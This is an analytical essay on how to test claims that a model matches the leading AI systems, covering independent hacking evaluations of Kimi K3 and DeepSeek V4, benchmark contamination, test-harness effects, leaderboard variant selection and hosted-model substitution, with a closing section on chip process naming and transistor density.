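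K3 was clearly well behind the best American models at hacking, but the reference system makes a big difference to how far. In CAISI's earlier run of ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent, only about 6 points more than K3. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. (The two runs may not be exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in the first and 24.4 in the second.)

These results contradict people who took K3's first place in front-end coding as proof that it had caught up in general, but not Moonshot, which had published no hacking scores at launch. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six, based partly on an unofficial Epoch index score between those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

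*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security laboratory Irregular, also reports results between the two extremes. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in the CyScenarioBench suite. No publicly evaluated model had done so by the end of 2025, and closed models first did in early 2026. K3 solved no challenges in Irregular's hardest suite.

### The lag in hacking ability

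Earlier in July, UK AISI had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

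The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to keep a plan going over many steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far on them as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. UK AISI treats these networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

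Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. But UK AISI warned that its new figure couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in spring 2026.

The results for Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro suggest that a developer's own tests can agree with independent ones. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Moonshot claimed that it "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" and reported a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the independent Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open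 weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, four months before K3.1 Pro, so UK AISI concluded that the lag behind the leading closed models had "broadly held".

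*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights. If UK AISI tested the version without that data, the cut didn't stop K3.1 Pro from hacking as well as a leading model from June. A developer's claim to have weakened a model needs testing as much as a claim to have improved it.

### Why a model can do better on familiar tests

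The simplest explanation for V4's results is that V4 is a somewhat weaker model, which scores about as well as the leading model on easy tests but falls behind on hard ones. This would explain the results without any cheating. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores, from 74 percent on FrontierScience to 32 percent on the hacking test.

This doesn't explain why V4 did so well on DeepSeek's 21 benchmarks, some of which are hard. Someone could find out by running GPT-5.4 mini on them. If it also scored close to Opus 4.6, the benchmarks would not distinguish well between models. If it scored much lower, V4 would have some advantage on those benchmarks that CAISI's tests don't detect.

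Easy tests, such as the mathematics ones, are part of the problem. *DeepSeek-V4* shows a similar pattern in DeepSeek's own study of Chinese writing. V4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on 62.7 percent of everyday writing tasks, but Opus 4.5 did better than V4 on the hardest prompts.

Contamination is harder to establish. A model that has seen a public test's answers should do better on it than on a held-out test of the same skill, so it is tempting to compare SWE-bench Verified with PortBench. The scores are from CAISI's two assessments:

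| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 and V4 do much worse on the held-out test, PortBench, than on the public test, but so does GPT-5.4 mini. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and trails it by 17 on PortBench. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score rose 8 points on the public test but less than 1 on PortBench. These differences are more likely to arise because translating a program and fixing a bug are different skills, and some models are better at one than the other. If the Chinese models' scores were taken as proof of contamination, Anthropic's would be suspect too.

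Chinese models have also done badly on public tests. CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking and found it within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but 33 points behind on Cybench, a hacking test. Both tests were public, so the size of the gap can't depend only on whether a test is secret.

A developer can also train a model on many practice tasks that resemble a known benchmark without using its questions. The model does get better at that type of task, but the improvement may not carry over to others. This isn't cheating, and it's very hard to detect from outside. In *Import AI 465*, Clark found K3's scores exceptionally strong but noticed a brittleness that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", the slang term for this. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and offered no measurement. DeepSeek seems to have expected the same suspicion,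 since it cited V4's good results on two tests involving many outside tools as evidence that V4 also does well outside DeepSeek's own software.

Training towards known task types fits the evidence better than outright contamination does. It would produce the longer lag that Ihle's team measured on private tests. It would also explain why the Chinese models can be weak on public tests in areas such as hacking, if their developers trained them less for those areas. But no one has separated the two causes for these three models. That would take the training data, which outsiders don't have even when they can download the weights.

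### Imitating a stronger model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could have a similar effect. The best-known early study is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues. They trained language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

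Benchmarks gave a very different result. On tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original small model and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but often got facts wrong. Adding more copied answers helped little, while starting from a better base model helped a lot.

The 2026 evidence supports part of the 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues. Human voters still overrate some models. They ranked K3 above Fable 5 in Arena's front-end ranking, although Moonshot itself rated Fable 5 higher overall. But K3 differs from the small models in the study, which borrowed another model's style. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest of those imitators, and it made real progress in hacking tests, where a convincing style earns no credit. Whatever else it did, Moonshot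 seems to have followed the study's recommendation to build better base models.

Several people have accused Moonshot of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that it had trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder reports. Anthropic has accused Z.ai and Alibaba as well as Moonshot, Gordon notes, and Beijing has called such claims groundless.

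The government evaluations of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 measured what the models can do, not how developers trained them, so none of the evaluations found that distillation had taken place. The term can also be confusing. *DeepSeek-V4* describes "on-policy distillation" as a central part of the company's method, but the teachers were specialist models that DeepSeek had trained itself. This is a standard technique, and its use does not show that DeepSeek distilled another developer's models.

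Even if the distillation accusation is true, it may not explain much of K3's performance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that this performance can't "be explained away by distillation", in a comment reproduced by thezvi. Ball's employer competes with Moonshot and would benefit from the opposite conclusion, so his remark deserves some weight. In thezvi's own view, distillation clearly contributed but doesn't come close to explaining everything. Anthropic also released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out, so Moonshot could hardly have used Fable's answers except late in training.

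The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's safety filters block answers about advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's output would see plenty of ordinary programming and little hacking. The hypothesis is reasonable, but two other results count against it as a general explanation. V4 and GLM-5.2 also trailed badly on PortBench, and there is no safety reason to block the translation of a program. K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 on the new simulated networks, so if a shortage of copied answers held K3 back, Moonshot overcame it within months.

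### The case against the testers

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which administers the controls on chip exports to China. In a statement released with CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It pointed out that the gap between the US and China was widening on CAISI's chart but stayed about the same on the Artificial Analysis index.

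Outsiders also cannot check whether PortBench's tasks are fair or whether its scoring works, because the tasks are secret, which protects them from contamination. CAISI said in May 2026 that it planned to release an in-depth description of the test, but its July report contains only a short paragraph on it.

It may not protect every developer's model equally, either. CAISI runs open-weight models on servers that it controls, whereas it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If PortBench's tasks leaked to anyone, an American company would be the likelier recipient. I have no evidence

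 that this has happened, but the risk runs in the opposite direction from the one people usually worry about.

The most serious technical objection is that the testers may not get open models to perform as well as they can. UK AISI admits that its set-up probably underestimates them slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. V4's larger drop on SWE-bench Verified could be a sign of the same problem at CAISI. Both institutes also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on American models to measure their full capabilities. This is sensible for judging danger, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse some of the same requests.

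CAISI has good answers to some of this criticism. It fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA and Z.ai's on GPQA and a mathematics test. It has also published findings favorable to Chinese developers, including that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release.

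The British results are the best evidence against the charge of political bias. Using its own 70 tasks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. CAISI found the same using different tests.

These answers leave three gaps. A tester who fixes the list of tests in advance can still choose ones on which it expects certain models to struggle. CAISI already knew from its 2025 report that DeepSeek's models were weakest at software and hacking. Including those subjects affects the eight-month figure, but it doesn't make the list unfair, since hacking is a large part of CAISI's job.

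UK AISI's results support CAISI's only on hacking. UK AISI hasn't checked CAISI's estimates of overall ability. The two institutes ran the K3 study jointly, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

An independent test that matches a developer's GPQA score shows that the model answers questions properly, but not that it performs at its best on a programming task that takes hundreds of steps in CAISI's harness and with its token limits. CAISI could test this by running V4 on SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's harness. If the score rose to about 80 percent, the eight-month estimate would probably be somewhat too long.

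### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

American developers' scores can also fall when someone else runs the test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, on which no other model had reached 2 percent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured its score at about 10 percent. That drop is proportionally far larger than V4's on SWE-bench Verified.

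OpenAI's and Epoch's tests of o3 differed in several ways. OpenAI said its December result came from "aggressive" use of computing time. Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used a more powerful harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products.

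OpenAI hadn't made up its 25 percent score, and its December chart also showed a lower figure close to the one Epoch later measured. But the 25 percent got the attention, and most readers would have assumed it described the model they would be able to use.

OpenAI also had the unusual advantage of having paid for FrontierMath and having access to most of its problems and solutions. This arrangement became widely known only after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and solutions, and Epoch held some problems back as a check. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Still, if a Chinese developer had funded a benchmark, held most of the answers and then announced a score two and a half times what an outside tester found, American commentators would probably have suspected contamination first.

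## How test conditions and model versions change the result

OpenAI's and Epoch's tests of o3 differed in several ways, so outsiders couldn't tell which difference had lowered the score. A more informative experiment keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the harness. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published such an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

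### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares a model's efficiency with that of human players, so Astra's 62.7 percent isn't the share of games it solved.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and as the model plays, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's programming interface. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and the other, called compaction, condenses the earlier part of a session that has grown too long.

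The table shows four of the six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

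With the Provider Adapter, effort level hardly changed Astra's score. Even at the lowest setting, Astra scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The two headline scores come from different effort levels, so the difference between them isn't purely the effect of the harness. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

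OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 percent, and to find out why, its researchers examined the model's attempts. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI ran this test itself and stood to gain from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

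ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it tests all developers' models under the same conditions. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both keep the model's reasoning, so a test that discards it doesn't measure what most customers use.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither harness is neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so their scores may drop more without it than those of a model that usually relies on notes. If each developer supplies its own harness, the scores partly reflect how well each harness was built. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

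Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 99.9 percent for Astra, 7.8 for Sol and 30.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a footnote disclosing that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that the site's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 to Sol's 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement. Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so much of Astra's 70-point lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table could come from the harness.

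Astra's 62.7 percent score supports the claim that it is far better than Sol at learning unfamiliar games from its own notes. Its 99.9 percent score supports the claim that, with its memory features switched on, it plays these games at least as efficiently as people do. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. But the 99.9 percent score isn't a valid basis for ranking Astra against models that had no such features. To claim a match with Astra, a developer would need about 63 percent on the Standard harness or nearly 100 percent with its own harness. A score of 65 percent with its own harness wouldn't show a match on either basis.

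OpenAI also changed the scores it reported around the time of the launch. The draft it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6 percent, ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, while the final post gave 99.9 percent, the figure for high effort. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level. The Next Web adds that the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 percent to 78 after publication, then rose to 83. In explanation, OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. If so, a two-point lead in such a table is weak evidence that one model is better.

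### Harness effects on other tests

A harness that loses earlier information is unusually harmful in games that a player has to learn by playing. The choice of harness usually matters less on coding tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, of which only the largest was clearly more than chance would explain. Token use varied far more, with some harnesses using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

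Some apparent harness effects are caused by set-up problems. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. In the paper's own experiments, no harness was consistently best, and one that helped one model could hurt another. The paper also warns that many comparisons rely on a single run, so nobody can tell whether changing the harness affected the score more than rerunning the test would have.

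These effects are a bigger problem for claims that two models are equal than for claims that one is much better. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, one model's score varied by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses, while scores varied by up to 16.8 points across twelve models. A change of harness probably wouldn't erase a 15-point lead, but it might break a tie. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot ranked in the same order in all three harness settings tested. But when each switched from Claude Code to its own developer's harness, the Moonshot model gained about three times as much as the OpenAI model, so testing every model in Claude Code may slightly underrate Moonshot's.

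### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also enter a different model from the one it releases, or enter many and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Arena published a score only for the version that a developer released.

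The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way.

Because measured ratings are uncertain, a developer can raise its score by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. If 95 percent of measured ratings fall within 20 points of the true rating, their standard deviation is about 10 points. The highest of 27 ratings is, on average, about two standard deviations above the true rating, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,220. A rival that enters an equally good model once can expect 1,200. The advantage would be about 15 points with 10 copies and about 6 points with two.

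Real variants aren't identical, which makes the bias harder to see. Suppose their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of 27 would then score about 1,236. About 25 of the extra 36 points would come from finding a better variant, and the other 11 would come from luck.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, defended private testing in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that this helps developers find their best models. LMArena estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new users voted. It also correctly noted that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. However, the ranking still placed one copy above the other.

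The operators were right to object to the paper's claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation and depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had capacity for. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses that Cohere had complained that Arena showed its model to voters too rarely.

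Arena's reply leaves open whether developers should be able to hide their other scores. Willison objected that the policy encourages developers to game the ranking and hides evidence of how well they build useful models in general. If all 27 of Meta's scores were public, people could tell whether the best one was typical.

In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that it had tested anonymously before release (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The tag stays until enough people have voted on the released model. This deals with luck, because a variant that scored well by chance has no advantage in new votes, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters.

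Llama 4 is an example of that second problem, because new votes would have kept favouring the customised version that Meta had entered. The ordinary Llama 4 Maverick ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautioned that score differences were often small and that some old models ranked above popular Claude models. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

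The customised Llama's score was evidence that Meta could build a chatbot that Arena's voters liked, but it gave little evidence of how the downloadable Llama 4 compared with its rivals.

### Which model is the host running?

Even if a developer tests the exact model it releases, customers may get something different. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through hosting companies. A host can store the parameters less precisely to cut costs, add its own instructions before the customer's message, or set the model up incorrectly.

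*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a hosted model is the same as the one its developer published. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the hosted model and to a reference copy made from the published weights. Language models choose their words partly at random, so identical copies give different answers. The test therefore measures how similar the answers are, character by character. If the models are the same, two answers from different sources should be about as similar, on average, as two from the same source. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the source labels at random and repeat the calculation many times.

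When the researchers altered models themselves, the test typically caught the change 77 percent of the time with about 10 answers per prompt. They then checked 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's versions failed, as did three of Amazon's four. The answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every check. Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses, and the company learned of the results only on publication.

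A different model isn't necessarily worse. The size of the deviation was only moderately related to the change in accuracy on a programming test. Passing the test doesn't prove that two models are the same, because a small sample can miss a real difference, as with the ten-question test described earlier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on unofficial resellers of closed models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's. It also warned that passing doesn't certify that a seller is serving the right model.

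A hosted model may fail a test even when its weights are correct, because instructions added by the host change its answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the token counts reported for 75 hosted open models with the counts expected from the tester's message. The counts didn't match for 44 percent of the models, and some hosts had added hidden instructions. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites *AgentProv*'s finding that the 2024 test wrongly rejects 67 percent of correctly labeled models when someone has added a prompt. Some of the 11 failures in 2024 could therefore have been Meta's weights with extra text.

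Parikh's own method is designed to identify which model is answering, rather than to test whether two sources are identical. It uses questions such as "Name a sound" because each model tends to repeat its own one-word answers. In trials with 94 models, it identified the right model from 40 answers 92.5 percent of the time.

In October 2026 Parikh applied the method to 96 hosted versions of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Ninety-two matched the model the host advertised. One of the other four seems to have been the right model with reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. The last was Google's Gemma 4, sold as Llama 4 Maverick. Two of its three answers identified it as Gemma, and its token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The host insisted it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts. By 20 October OpenRouter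 no longer listed it.

Outright substitution therefore seems rare, but a single bad host can still spoil a test. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick that didn't specify a host returned the token counts of the host running Gemma instead. Anyone who benchmarked "Llama 4 Maverick" that way would have been testing a mixture of two companies' models. Eighteen hosts that passed Parikh's identification test gave answers that differed significantly from those of other hosts of the same model. At least some of these eighteen had chosen a different reasoning setting.

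Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosts also differ in speed, error handling and the length of text that a model will accept. The researchers run a business that chooses hosts for customers, so they benefit if people think the choice matters. But a limit on text length can plainly make a model useless for a long document.

A tester can avoid most of this by running an open model on its own servers, as CAISI does, or by using the developer's service. CAISI also matched the developer's GPQA score, but a match is only a weak check on the hosting. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little detectable connection between how far a hosted model deviated from its reference and how well it scored on GPQA.

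Closed models have the same problem, and outsiders can't compare their weights. OpenAI notes that it tested its GPT models in its research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers.

### When testers can't reach the reference system

Anyone who claims to match the leading model needs a reliable score for that model, and in June 2026 independent testers struggled to get one. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with filters for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a filter caught a test question in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and testers had to search the logs to find out. Through the programming interface, Fable 5 refused, and the tester could either pass the question to Opus 4.8 or count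 it as a failure.

The way a tester scores refused questions can greatly change the result. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 at 93.2 percent on GPQA, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.6 percent, in 94th place. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent in CAISI's test, which puts it either 1.8 points behind Fable 5 or 35.8 points ahead. Neither comparison measures the two models' scientific knowledge.

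The effect was much smaller on tests with few filtered topics. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.1 to 74.9 percent. Artificial Analysis included answers from Opus 4.8, an older model, on about 8 percent of its tasks, so its first-place score for Fable 5 is partly based on Opus 4.8's answers.

Another solution is to score only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Agents' Last Exam did this after Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of its tasks. On the rest, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8 percent and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8 percent. This score better reflects the model's ability, but only on subjects that the filters allow. The filtered subjects include hacking, where a rival's claim to have caught up matters most.

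ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize didn't want to hand over its private questions. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its table of ARC-AGI-3 results had a blank for Fable 5, so nobody could tell from that benchmark whether Astra had overtaken Fable 5.

Even a good score for Fable 5 can go out of date, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time. Anthropic temporarily withdrew its newest models soon after the launch, and Arena later recalculated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. A claim to match Fable 5 should therefore give the test date and explain how the tester treated refusals.

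Access to the Mythos models was even more limited. Some government institutes could test Mythos Preview, but most researchers had to rely on others' published results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how much they could learn that way. Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software weaknesses and in turning known weaknesses into working attacks. Sceptics answered that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

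Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure skill at building attacks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap a little, and some of the scores came from Anthropic itself. Still, scores jumped on several tests that models had not yet come close to maxing out, so the claim about building attacks looks sound.

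The two sides disagreed partly because they were describing different versions of Mythos Preview. The sceptics who reported a tie with GPT-5.5 had tested an early version, which was indeed very close to it. Anthropic was describing the much stronger version it gave its partner companies in April. Several of the first benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference between that version and GPT-5.5.

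Epoch couldn't establish how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses, because every public test of that skill was already too easy. At 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Several other AI scanners had already checked the code, so there may have been little left to find. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would show how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview.

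## Chips said to match a leading manufacturing process

The usual claim about a chip's manufacturing process, that it is "5nm" or "5nm-equivalent", is hard to settle because it doesn't refer to a measurable length. Manufacturing claims should otherwise be easier to settle than claims about models, since anyone can buy a chip, cut it open and measure what is inside, while testers can only sample what a model can do.

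### How the names lost their meaning

Until the mid-1990s, the number in a manufacturing process's name measured real dimensions on the chip. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore, explains that it stood for both gate length and half-pitch, which were about equal. Gate length was the distance between a transistor's two electrodes, and half-pitch was half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. Each new generation made both about 30 percent smaller. A rectangle with sides 30 percent shorter has about half the area, so about twice as many transistors fit on a chip.

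Then chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than wires, and had to choose which dimension to advertise. EDACafe (2020), summarising the industry's technology roadmap, says marketing pressure in the 1990s led companies to switch from the half-pitch to an average of half-pitch and gate length. Some later used gate length alone, which gave the smallest number. Eventually gates almost stopped shrinking, but the numbers in the names kept falling. Intel's 22nm chips of 2011 had 26nm gates and a half-pitch of 40nm. For 5nm chips, the roadmap expected gates 48nm apart and wires 36nm apart. DV Hardware quotes Philip Wong of TSMC comparing node numbers to car models, such as the BMW 5 series.

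The number in each new process name is still roughly 0.7 times the last, which suggests that density doubled, whether or not it did. Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that some companies had moved to the next name with little or no increase in density. Intel's own names made its processes look older than they were.

Four years later Intel renamed its processes instead. Intel (2021) pointed out that names had stopped matching gate length in 1997, and announced that its next process, until then "10nm Enhanced SuperFin", would be called Intel 7. The one after it, until then "7nm", became Intel 4. Renaming the processes didn't change their transistors. Intel was also starting to make chips for outside customers, who would compare its names with TSMC's.

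The renaming was fairly honest. WikiChip's *Intel 2021 Process Technology Update* (2021) called it unnecessary, but said that Intel's 10nm had always been closer to other companies' 7nm than to their 10nm, and was slightly denser than their 7nm. The name "Intel 4" is harder to judge. Chipmakers give designers libraries of ready-made circuit cells, some dense and some fast. Intel 4 had only fast cells, with about 123 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's 5nm process has about 92 million in its fast cells and 138 million in its dense ones, so Intel 4 is denser than TSMC's fast cells but less dense than its dense ones.

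### What someone can measure instead

Three physical lengths largely determine how many transistors fit in a given area. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, and cell height is the height of the rows in which designers arrange circuits.

Bohr's proposed density measure counts the transistors in two common circuits. A simple one, the NAND gate, has four transistors and gets 60 percent of the weight. A more complicated one, the scan flip-flop, gets 40 percent. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* assumes that the flip-flop has 32 transistors, and that in most recent processes the two circuits are 3 and 19 gate pitches wide. This gives

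density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height)

The numerator is about 1.474. Angstronomics measured a gate pitch of 51nm and a cell height of 210nm on images of an Apple chip made with TSMC's 5nm process, N5. Dividing 1.474 by 51 × 210 square nanometres gives 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre.

Other people have published very different figures for the same process:

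| What the figure for TSMC's N5 describes | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|
| A block of memory cells | 286 |
| TSMC's advertised improvement, applied to its 7nm density | 171–177 |
| Dense logic cells, from measured dimensions | 137.6 |
| A whole chip, Apple's A14 | 134 |
| Fast logic cells, from measured dimensions | 92.3 |

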